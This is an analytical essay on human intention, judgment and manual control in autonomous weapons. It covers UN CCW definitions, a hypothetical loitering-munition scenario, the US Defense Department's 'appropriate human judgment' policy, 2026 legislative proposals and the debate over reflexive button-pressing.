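# Human intention, judgment and manual control in the use of force by autonomous weapons

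## What can it mean for a person to be involved when an autonomous weapon uses force?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (uses force against) targets without a human carrying out those steps. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. The Exeter law professor Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the US Navy's Phalanx as the best-known case. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun against missiles and aircraft that entered service in 1980, searches, tracks, fires and checks the result with no input from its operator during the engagement. Armed forces have so far used such systems mostly against things that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning are widening the range of targets and places. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous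 weapons* (2026) reported that countries are already developing and using weapons that select and attack targets unaided.

Few people in the debate over autonomous weapons want to remove humans from the use of force altogether, but they disagree about what human involvement requires. Some governments, lawyers and philosophers hold that a person is involved when the strike carries out a human intention formed with judgment, however little that person did by hand. We call this view the intention account. Others ask for meaningful human control, in which a person has enough understanding, time and power over the weapon's use for the control to be real. Still others think a machine should never decide to kill, whatever a person intended.

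### Where governments discuss these weapons, and how they define them

Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty through which states restrict or ban weapons that they consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block a decision that most want. The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Non-party states, international organizations and campaign groups may also attend, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE drafts and recommends but cannot make law. In November 2026 the parties gave it two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. According to JURIST's *UN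 arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they put off deciding whether that instrument will be legally binding.

From 2024 to 2026 the group worked from a "rolling text", a draft of the elements such an instrument might contain. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript that he had proposed the draft as a synthesis of what states had put forward. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains a characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that delegations provisionally agreed on. It describes a LAWS as a functionally integrated whole, made up of one or more weapons and other technology, that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human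 operator".

Delegations clarified that a system still fits the characterization when a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Calling a weapon "autonomous" therefore does not mean that it chooses its own enemies or purposes. Sari describes the usual working assumption, which is that people choose the type of target in advance by writing a target profile, the set of sensor readings that makes an autonomous weapon treat something as a target. The weapon then finds individual targets by comparing its sensor data with the profile.

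The wording has since moved, after a dispute among governments over several of its terms. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the formula in the final report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026, which covers a system with the capability to identify, select and engage targets "in a way that results in loss of life", again without intervention by a human operating it. In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding of that formula before adoption, and a machine-made United Nations transcript preserves it. What a system can do decides the matter, whatever its designers built it for. If people name a class of targets and the system determines which members of the class to attack, the system still counts. He distinguished this from a specific group that the attackers have determined for themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. (The US Defense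 Department's directive on autonomy draws a similar line.)

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition. Project Maven, a US program, labels objects in video and satellite images for human analysts and has no physical effect of its own. At least one human decision comes between the output of such a decision-support system and any use of force, as Sari points out, whereas an autonomous weapon delivers the force itself. Sari also notes that some of these tools may reduce the operator's decision to confirming a recommendation.

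### A radar hunt

Lawyers and diplomats often reason about these weapons using invented but realistic cases. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a catalogue of them, *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026). The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists four workshops where GGE delegates could work through its scenarios during their final session.

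In a similar case, a commander knows that the enemy has mobile air-defense radars in a 10 km by 10 km area, but nobody knows exactly where. She launches a loitering munition to find and destroy such radars. This weapon circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into it. Its target profile consists of the signals that the radars emit. It searches for two hours. It has no radio link, so after launch nobody can view its sensor data, approve its dive or call it back.

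The munition is an autonomous weapon under either wording. The commander set the type of target, the area and the time, and the munition chooses the specific target and attacks it. Her intention to hit equipment rather than people does not change this. In the December text, delegations agreed that the possibility of using a weapon only to destroy objects does not exclude it from the characterization. The September formula seems to cover the munition too, since a warhead that can wreck a radar vehicle can also kill the crew.

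### Three rules of law

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to this entire attack. In the December text, delegations affirmed that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The munition therefore cannot obey or break the law, and the duties belong to people such as the commander.

The rule of distinction allows attackers to direct force only at combatants and other military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits them from launching an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying that the target is a military objective.

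Proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so, as Sari argues, the commander has to verify the target before weighing the civilian harm. But at launch she has no particular radar to verify, and lawyers dispute whether she can complete both steps in advance.

### The attack from beginning to end

People can affect the radar hunt, or a variant of it, at seven points: design, testing, planning, launch, supervision, approval and abort. The earliest may come years before the launch.

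At the design stage, engineers determine which signals the munition can tell apart, how close a match has to be before it dives, and what happens if it finds nothing. They also largely control several of the measures that delegations listed in the December text. These include mechanisms for self-destruction or deactivation, and safeguards that stop a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a human, for instance through machine learning in flight.

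Testers then run the weapon in realistic simulations to learn what it confuses, for example whether it can distinguish an air-defense radar from the weather radar at a civilian airport. Lawyers review whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances, and instructors teach officers its limits. Any of these people may find a reason to keep the weapon out of service, but they don't know where or when it will be used or which civilians will be there.

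The decision to use force takes shape during planning. In NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, staff select targets in advance by gradually narrowing down the candidates. The alliance's political council decides which sets of targets may be considered, and the commander gives guidance. Analysts find and describe candidates. Reviewers then check whether each one is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. Staff rank the targets that pass, assess proportionality and put the approved ones on a final list. Even then, the crew must make a "positive identification" before firing, which means confirming that what they are about to attack is the target on the list. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, staff apply the same criteria faster and less formally.

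In the radar hunt, a machine performs the last steps of this process. The commander cannot put a particular radar on a target list because no one has found one yet. She can still decide that radars of this type are lawful and worthwhile targets, study who lives and travels in the area, and choose the boundaries and hours of the search. These choices match limits that delegations proposed in the December text on the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. The munition has to find and identify a radar itself. Sari expects autonomous weapons to perform only such late tasks for the foreseeable future, because their onboard processing capacity is far more limited than that of a headquarters.

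The commander's last chance to act is at launch. She can still decide not to launch if a new report places a column of refugees on the road through the area. After launch, her information becomes more and more out of date. A truck driving at 50 km/h crosses 10 km in twelve minutes, so all the vehicles in the area could be replaced by others several times before the two hours are up.

A radio link would add the remaining three points. An operator could supervise the munition by watching its sensor data as it came in, approve an attack before the munition dived, or abort an attack already under way. A munition that always waited for approval would no longer engage targets by itself, so it would hardly be autonomous. One that could switch between the two modes probably still would be, because the September formula depends on what a weapon is capable of doing. Without a link, the commander has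 only the limits that she and the engineers set beforehand. The two-hour clock will end the search at the same time whether the area contains radars or only civilian vehicles.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons commonly classify them by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of detecting, choosing and striking a target. A person is in the loop if the weapon finds a target and then waits for that person's approval to attack. A person is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while that person watches and can stop it. Humans are out of the loop if nobody can intervene after activation. The radar munition could fit any of the three categories with small changes to its equipment. Adding a link and a consent button would put the operator in the loop, while a stop button instead of a consent button would put the operator on the loop. The version that the commander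 launched leaves humans out of the loop.

Labels such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe what information reaches a person and which controls they can use, not how well they think. Suppose two officers must each give approval before a weapon dives at a target. One checks the signal against the morning's intelligence and a map of nearby houses, and sometimes refuses, while the other accepts whatever appears on the screen. Both are in the loop. A commander who spent two days studying the area before launching the weapon is out of the loop, though she may have thought harder about the attack than either officer.

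Position still matters, because the careful commander cannot respond to anything she learns after launch, while the inattentive officer could.

The word "loop" is also ambiguous. The commander is outside the loop if it covers only the munition's own cycle of search, match and dive, but inside it if it covers the whole targeting process, because she chose the category, the place and the time. Sari finds the same ambiguity in "target selection". If selection includes a person's choice of category, even a fully autonomous weapon never does all of it. The machine does all of it only if selection is defined as finding a particular target within that category, which leaves out the person's contribution.

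### Control, intervention, judgment and intention

The loop labels are a crude tool partly because "human involvement" can refer to at least four different things.

A person has manual control of a weapon when they operate it step by step, which includes aiming it, guiding it or approving each shot. A pilot who steers a missile onto a bridge by camera has manual control, and so does an officer who approves a weapon's dives without looking.

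The power to intervene is the ability to stop or change an attack after it has begun. A supervisor with a working stop button has this power even if she never uses it or is asleep. Preset limits, such as a timer, are only a partial substitute, because no one decides to stop the attack at the moment the limit is reached. Delegations treated them as a substitute in the December text by calling for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" weapons that disable themselves.

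Human judgment over the use of force is a person's reasoned decision about whether force may be used, and where, when and against what. The person can make this decision long before the strike. For example, a commander exercises judgment when she decides against letting the weapon operate over a larger area because a town lies at its edge.

Intention is what a person means to bring about. In this example, the person intends to destroy enemy air-defense radars in that area during those two hours.

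Intention, judgment and manual control can each be present without the others. An operator can steer a weapon by hand to coordinates from headquarters with no idea what is there, and so exercise manual control with almost no judgment about the target. A commander can fully intend to destroy the radars but order the attack in a rage, without considering the people who live around them. Even when the commander's judgment is excellent, the intention can fail, as when the munition dives into an airport's weather radar that the commander never meant to attack.

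In the radar hunt as described, the commander has formed an intention and exercised judgment, but she has no manual control of the dive and cannot intervene after launch. Someone who thinks the attack has enough human involvement must explain why she needs neither manual control nor the power to intervene, while someone who thinks it has too little must say which of them she needed and how she would have used it.

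## How does the account based on intention and judgment work?

The fullest official statement of the intention account is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a working paper that the United States submitted to the GGE in August 2018. It draws heavily on Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The radar hunt raised the question of why a commander might need neither manual control of a weapon nor the power to stop it, and the paper offers an answer.

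### The argument

The delegation did not lay the paper out as a formal argument, but the reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. When force is necessary, the key issue between people and machines is whether the force carries out the intentions of commanders and operators.
2. Weapons that do what these people intend allow them to carry out their intention to obey the law of war and spare civilians.
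3. Control over a weapon is a useful means to such ends, but not an end in itself.
4. A person can control a weapon without exercising judgment over the use of force, and can exercise judgment without controlling the weapon by hand.
5. Autonomous functions sometimes carry out human intentions better than manual control does.

Governments should therefore ask whether people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and whether weapons do what those people intend, rather than demand manual control for its own sake.

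Premise 2 helps only if the intention is lawful. If an officer means to shell a crowded market, a weapon that follows that intention more closely makes the crime easier. So following intention can't be the only standard, which is presumably why the paper pairs it with judgment.

Premise 3 is true, but it does not by itself rule out control as the standard. The United States points out that the CCW and its protocols aim at distinction, proportionality and precautions rather than at human control as such. Control matters insofar as it serves those aims. But governments often regulate means. They limit driving speed, for example, as a means to road safety. To rule out control as the standard, one also has to show that other means work as well, or that no general rule about control would be useful. The US delegation argued the latter, and wanted states to share their practices and review their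 own weapons instead. It said that people control different weapons in such different ways that lessons about one may not apply to another, and that new technology may make any standard obsolete soon after states adopt it. The paper gives little evidence for these claims about engineering and regulation.

The first half of premise 4 rests on the example of an operator who approves strikes by reflex. For the second half, the delegation argued that automation can take over basic tasks and leave an operator more time to understand the wider situation. People can also decide in advance when, where and how a weapon will use force, as the commander did in the radar hunt.

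The United States supports premise 5 mostly with examples of weapons that armed forces already have. Hellfire and Javelin missiles home in on a target that an operator has identified. The High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) and the SMArt 155 artillery shell sense categories of targets that people have programmed into them and steer themselves to what they find. The delegation denied that such a weapon takes over a human decision when it "selects" a target. It argued that the people who fired the weapon wanted a specific military effect, and that the sensors and software help them achieve it. HARM is similar to the munition in the radar hunt, but it does not circle for two hours first.

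One example in the paper is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force developed to prevent pilots from accidentally flying sound aircraft into the ground. When the system detects an imminent collision, it takes control of the aircraft, and it returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot has no manual control during those few seconds, but the aircraft still does what the pilot would want it to do.

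This example is a good counterexample to the idea that less control always means less fidelity to human purposes, but it is a weaker guide to targeting. A pilot's wish not to hit the ground hardly ever depends on the circumstances, and a computer can detect that the ground is near without interpreting anyone's behavior. The commander's wish to destroy a radar does depend on circumstances, such as whether a column of refugees is passing it. The pilot also bears much of the risk if the avoidance system fails, whereas a weapon's mistakes can kill strangers. So the example supports premise 5, which is qualified by "sometimes", but it doesn't show how often autonomous weapons will do better than people.

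The delegation objected to making control over the weapon itself the test, but it did not reject every kind of control. It claimed that smart weapons have increased states' control over the use of force.

### Unintended engagements and the cease-fire

If force is meant to carry out human intentions, it fails when it does something else. US policy calls this an unintended engagement, defined as a use of force that damages people or objects the human operators did not intend to target. Obvious examples are accidental attacks on civilians or friendly forces, but the term also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An unintended engagement can happen without the weapon breaking down, for example if an enemy fools it. The 2012 directive, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quoted, lists jamming, decoys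 and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure.

Under the definition, whether an engagement is unintended depends on what people intended, not on the weapon's specifications. A weapon can therefore work perfectly and still produce an unintended engagement. The United States gives the example of a cease-fire negotiated after an attack is authorized but before the weapon strikes.

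Suppose the commander in the radar hunt launches her munition at 10:00, and a cease-fire takes effect at 10:40. At 11:15 the munition finds a real enemy radar inside the area and dives into it. The type of target, the place and the time match what she authorized. But she no longer wants the strike, and on the American view it could count as unintended.

This seems right because orders have unwritten conditions. The commander meant to destroy the radars of an enemy she was fighting. Engineers can build a condition into a target profile only if the weapon's sensors can detect whether it holds, and sensors that detect radar signals cannot detect a cease-fire.

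The directive's 2012 text requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe consistent with what the commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further human input. This rule would stop a munition that was still searching at 15:00, but not the strike at 11:15, which falls well within the two hours the commander chose. A munition without a radio link also couldn't request her input. A shorter time limit would make the facts less likely to change during the search, but it would not help the munition detect a change.

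The concept of an unintended engagement also does not cover deliberate attacks on civilians. If an operator targets civilians and the weapon hits them, the weapon has done what the operator meant it to do, so the objection has to come from the law or from the requirement of judgment.

### How much judgment is "appropriate"?

The directive's 2012 wording requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every case. The right level can differ across weapons, domains such as sea and land, kinds of warfare, operational contexts, and even functions of the same weapon.

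The account's main example is air defense. Phalanx, the Aegis system on warships and the ground-based Patriot all have autonomous functions that help them target incoming missiles or other projectiles. They can hit their targets much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. If someone had to approve each shot, the missile might well arrive first. People can still exercise judgment earlier, when they decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, given the threat and the other aircraft nearby. The delegation concluded that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate, and it expected such cases to become more common as autonomous functions improve.

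Elsewhere in the paper, the delegation cited studies of accidents in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. It concluded that failures can often result from operator error, and that better training and closer adherence to procedures could prevent such mistakes. Even if this is right, the paper presents the same system both as a model of appropriately reduced human involvement and as a source of unintended engagements. Whether a crew exercises enough judgment seems to depend on its training and habits as well as on the system's design.

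The paper lists things that can affect the appropriate level but gives no method for weighing them. We might derive one from the examples by asking how fast the threat is, how easily the sensors can distinguish the target, how many civilians are nearby and how much harm a delay would do. All four answers favor using Phalanx on a warship far out at sea. The case for the radar hunt is weaker, because civilians drive through the area and the commander could perhaps wait. But we chose these questions ourselves, and an official could choose others without contradicting the directive.

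### From intention to effect

Several things can go wrong between the commander's intention and the strike, and the directive sets requirements for each. The United States sums up the purpose of these requirements by saying, in the directive's words, that weapons should "function as anticipated".

A weapon may behave differently in battle than it did on the test range. Testers therefore have to assess it under realistic conditions, including anything an adversary might do to it, and look for unexpected behavior that appears only in complex surroundings. The directive also requires safeties and protection against tampering, so that unauthorized people can't fire the weapon.

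The people using the weapon may misunderstand it. Before the department fields a system that uses autonomy in a new way, senior officials must determine that training, doctrine and procedures are good enough for operators and commanders to understand what the system can and cannot do. Other officials certify that the operators have had this training. Commanders may use the weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval.

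Even a trained operator may not be able to tell what the machine is doing. The interface therefore has to be easy for trained operators to understand, give them traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Finally, senior officials review weapons that use autonomy in new ways, before formal development and again before fielding. These reviews draw on military, acquisition, legal and policy expertise. The department conducts a separate legal review of any weapon it intends to buy.

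These measures would make the radar munition more trustworthy. However, testers can only measure whether it dives at signals that match its target profile, not whether the profile captures what a future commander will mean by "enemy air-defense radar" in a place the testers have never seen. For instance, the enemy may have abandoned a radar next to a village and left it switched on. Only the commander can account for such differences between the profile and her intention, and she needs to know the profile well enough to recognize them. Training may therefore be the most important of these measures.

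### Three ways to use an autonomous function

In March 2019 the US delegation submitted a companion paper, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It distinguishes three scenarios by what the commander or operator knows and wants at the time.

In one scenario, the person has already chosen a specific target or group of targets. An operator spots an enemy surface-to-air missile system and fires a missile at it. The missile compares the signals it receives with an onboard library of emissions, identifies the system and guides itself to it. In the delegation's view, the legal analysis is almost the same as for a "dumb" missile, since the operator is using the weapon in the same way. The autonomous function would make the missile illegal only if it made the weapon inherently indiscriminate, for example by directing it at random civilian objects.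 If the function is reliable, using it may even count as a feasible precaution.

In another scenario, the machine only informs the person's decision. A counter-battery radar, for example, works out where incoming shells came from, and artillery crews use this to direct their return fire. Whether someone may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective depends, among other things, on how accurate the machine is, how much weight the person gives its assessment relative to other evidence, and how urgent the decision is. According to the delegation, relying on the assessment seems reasonable in combat if false positives are very rare and intelligence reports support it, but striking at once seems unreasonable if false positives are common, the context contradicts the assessment, and there is time to find out more.

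In the remaining scenario, the weapon engages specific targets that the commander did not know about when she activated it. The paper's examples are an active protection system, which shoots down projectiles aimed at a vehicle or a site, and anti-tank mines at a mountain pass. The radar hunt also fits this scenario. The delegation conceded that the commander "would not expressly intend to strike a specific target" at activation but held that she can still comply with the law. To respect distinction, she can intend to attack only *potential* military objectives, such as any incoming projectiles, with a weapon reliable enough to direct force at them. Proportionality requires her to judge that the risk to civilians is not excessive. That is easier if rounds that miss self-destruct in flight and someone has warned civilian air traffic. She should also take other feasible precautions, such as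 monitoring the weapon. The delegation added that an autonomous weapon might be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage, in which case the law might favor using it.

The same weapon can be used in more than one of these scenarios. A missile with a signal library has a known target when it is fired at a radar that an officer has just located, but not when it is sent to search an area for radars that might be there. The United States warned that a weapon developed for known targets might cause unanticipated problems if people used it against unknown ones.

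The unknown-target case is also the hardest one for the idea of fidelity, because the commander's intention covers a category that she can describe narrowly or broadly. A dive into an airport's weather radar is an unintended engagement if she intends to destroy "enemy air-defense radars", but it carries out her intention exactly if she intends to destroy "anything in this area that emits a signal like this". The broader her description, the fewer engagements count as unintended. A supporter of the account would reply that no commander exercising proper judgment would adopt the broad version in a place with an airport. That is a fair reply, but it means that fidelity is a meaningful test only once judgment has limited what people may intend, so the account depends on how much judgment the standard requires.

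The comparison with mines is also less reassuring than it seems. The delegation used it to show that people can lawfully deploy a weapon without a specific target in mind, but states adopted special rules for mines, including a protocol to the CCW itself, rather than relying on the general rules alone.

### The directive from 2012 to 2026

Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy that the Defense Department can rewrite without asking Congress. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive classed a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", but did not prohibit such weapons. The United States wrote in the 2018 working paper that the requirement of appropriate judgment reflects "a deliberate decision to permit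 weapons" that make programmed "decisions" about targeting.

In January 2023, the Department of Defense replaced its 2012 directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The new text covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on crewed and remotely operated armed platforms, and still aims to minimize failures and their consequences. Inside Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, called it "not a major policy change". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) says that commanders and operators must still act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The new text also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

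Officials and outside experts disagree about what the policy requires. A Defense Department official told reporters in 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, said that the directive does not require a human in the loop and that the phrase never appears in department policy. The CSIS analysis fits the 2012 definition better, since a weapon that needs no further intervention after activation has no human in the loop. The official could still be right in the wider sense of "loop", but in that sense the radar munition also has a human in the loop.

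On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 version may no longer be in force. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for updating the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

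The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, and to make sure the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Steerability" means the ability to shape a system's behavior to pursue given objectives, which is close to fidelity to intention. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If the radar munition counts as an AI system, it would have trouble meeting this last requirement, since nobody can monitor or correct it after launch. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, although it insists on the chain of command and commanders' accountability.

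### Does "appropriate" exclude anything, and who decides?

An operator who approves strikes by reflex doesn't meet the standard, and neither does a commander who sends out a weapon she doesn't understand. The directive also prohibits fielding a novel autonomous weapon without the required review, unless an exemption applies. But these restrictions concern how people prepare and use a weapon. The word "appropriate" doesn't rule out any type of target or place, or limit how long a weapon may search.

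Two careful reviewers could therefore read the policy correctly and still disagree about the radar hunt. One might approve it because the commander studied the area for two days, chose a lawful type of target and limited the search to two hours. The other might reject it because two hours is too long to leave a weapon unsupervised where civilians live. Both would be judging whether the hunt was appropriate, and the word "appropriate" isn't precise enough to determine which of them is right.

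Flexible words are common in this field, including in the law of war, which requires "feasible" precautions and forbids "excessive" civilian harm. Few people think these rules are empty. Courts, foreign governments and scholars argue in public about what counts as excessive, using actual attacks as examples, and over time this gives the word some content.

The department itself decides what "appropriate" means in its policy. Senior officials decide before development and again before fielding, and commanders decide in the field. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including cyber weapons, according to CSIS. LawAI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the defense act for fiscal year 2026. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2023 that the department could not comment on the review process for "any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's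 *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. "Appropriate" may have a precise and demanding meaning inside the Pentagon, but outsiders can't tell, because the reviewers don't publish which levels of judgment they found too low or whether they have ever rejected a weapon.

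On June 4, 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), a bill on human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee then included much of it in its draft of the annual defense bill, along with a proposal from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which is stricter than requiring only that weapons allow it. The draft would also write the existing review process into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

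The committee also tried to define "appropriate". Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise the weapon and intervene in or terminate its operation. Fail-safe mechanisms must enable manual control, the people in charge must receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets. The radar munition would probably fail these requirements, since nobody can supervise it or take it over. Much of what the legislators required for appropriate judgment is control, which poses a difficulty for the 2018 argument, since it treated judgment and control as separate and warned against standards based on control.

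If these provisions became law, the department could not remove them by rewriting its directive. Small Wars Journal observed that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the president's order on that point. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) reported its bill on June 16, and the House passed its own on July 22. Negotiators released a merged text on December 8, 2026, which both chambers still had to approve. The June provisions will bind the department only if Congress enacts them in the final version.

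## What does the objection about reflexive button-pressing prove?

The best-known argument for the intention account is a few lines in the United States' 2018 paper. The delegation imagined an operator who might have "meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system" but who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes recommended by the weapon system". It wrote that such a person exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation used the example to show that judgment over force differs from control over a weapon.

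A better test of reflexive button-pressing than speed is whether the person would have refused if the screen had shown something else. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a fighter pilot who has only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy fighter beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, yet Horowitz and Scharre hold that the pilot has meaningful control. The pilot would presumably hold fire if the display identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the decision isn't reflexive.

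### Where the example comes from

Critics of autonomous weapons were using almost the same example five years earlier. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) describes a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. Article 36, the British group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", used the example to argue that putting a person in the loop does not ensure such control. Article 36 (2014) repeated it for the first CCW expert meeting, along with an example that no state was likely to defend, of a weapon that could "roam at will" and kill people without reporting back to anyone.

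At that meeting the American delegation already preferred to talk about judgment. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) recorded it as describing a policy of "appropriate" human judgment over the full range of activities in developing and using these weapons. Meier (2016) explained the choice of word in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, telling delegates that the relationship between people and machines extends through a weapon's whole development and use and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". He promised to say more at a later session, so the 2018 paper may not be the first American use of the button example. A 2024 submission by the United States to the UN Secretary-General repeats the 2018 passage almost word for word.

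### Two claims and four combinations

The argument makes two claims:

1. A person can control a weapon without exercising judgment over the use of force, as the reflexive operator does.
2. A person can exercise judgment over the use of force without controlling the weapon by hand, as a commander does when she plans an attack carefully and then launches a weapon that guides itself.

One possible case is enough to establish each claim, so neither claim shows how often operators approve strikes by reflex or how often commanders plan well.

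The American paper could have supported the second claim better. In its example, automation frees an operator from basic tasks, but the operator is still at the controls. This shows that automation can improve judgment, but not that people can exercise judgment without manual control. The commander in the radar hunt is a better example, because she studied the area for two days and could do nothing to the munition after launching it.

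If each can occur without the other, there are four combinations.

| | Judgment over the use of force | Little or no judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual control** | A drone crew watches a building, checks who is inside, and then aims a Hellfire missile at it | An operator approves every strike that a missile system recommends, whatever the screen shows |
| **No manual control** | A commander studies an area, sets limits, and launches a loitering munition against radars there | A commander releases the same munition over an area she knows nothing about |

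In both rows, the attack in the right-hand column is worse than the one on the left, but an attack in the bottom row isn't obviously worse than the one above it. This gives the argument much of its appeal. But the table leaves out whether the commander can intervene. The careful commander at the bottom left may or may not have a radio link that lets her call the munition back, and many people who don't mind the lack of manual control would object if she had no link.

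The top right-hand cell has a reported counterpart in the war in Gaza. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), operators who received human targets from Israel's Lavender system often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorizing a strike, and frequently did little more than rubber-stamp the recommendation. (Lavender was a source of targets rather than a weapon, so the match is imperfect.)

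### Why the two sides draw opposite conclusions

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for the CCW's April 2016 meeting, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 derive the demand for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who just presses a "fire" button in response to a computer, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in a substantive sense. They conclude that some human control is necessary and that it has to be substantial, and they use "meaningful" to name that threshold.

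So both sides start from the same operator. The Americans conclude that control is the wrong thing to ask for, while Roff and Moyes conclude that governments should ask for more of it. To see how this is possible, consider three statements:

- The reflexive operator has control.
- Control is all the human involvement that an attack needs.
- The reflexive operator is not involved enough.

Three claims can't all be true together: that an operator who presses a button reflexively has control, that human control is enough for the acceptable use of force, and that reflexive button-pressing is not enough. Both sides agree that reflexive button-pressing is not enough. The American delegation accepts that the reflexive operator has control, so it rejects control as a sufficient standard and proposes judgment instead. Roff and Moyes deny that the reflexive operator has control, so they can keep control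 as the standard.

The example doesn't favor either choice. The choice depends partly on what we mean by "control". In a thin sense, people control a weapon if it responds to what they do with the buttons and levers. In a thick sense, they must also understand what they are doing. The reflexive operator has only thin control. Ordinary English allows both senses. We might say that a daydreaming driver was in control of the car, because the steering worked, or that he wasn't, because he would have hit anything that stepped into the road.

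### From "not enough" to "not needed"

Both sides can therefore agree that pressing a button is not sufficient for judgment. This counts against any rule that a consent button and a person to press it would satisfy, and against the assumption that a weapon with a human in the loop is carefully supervised. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, reports that some participants in the debate do regard a button press before an attack as sufficient human control.

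Even if operators approve strikes by reflex, someone may still need to be present at the moment of attack. Suppose a pharmacist initials every prescription without reading it. Her initials don't make the medicine safe, but that doesn't mean pharmacies can stop checking prescriptions, since we might want her to read them instead. Similarly, we could give the operators more time, better information and fewer targets, and the button example gives no reason to remove them instead.

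That reason has to come from the second claim, that a careful commander can exercise judgment without manual control. This claim is not enough on its own, because critics can accept it. Human Rights Watch (2025), a leading advocate of a treaty on these weapons, agrees that absolute human control is not required. To show that nobody needs to be able to act at the time of the strike, one must also show that the commander's earlier judgment still fits the facts when the weapon attacks. Sometimes it does, as when a munition flies for thirty seconds toward an isolated radar and there is little time for anything to change. In the cease-fire case, the judgment was sound when the commander made it but out of date an hour later.

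The American policy acknowledges this difficulty. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), Firlej and Taeihagh quote the button passage and read it as favoring judgment built in at the design stage over direct control. But they point out that the directive still relies on direct control in its rule for weapons that can't complete an engagement as intended.

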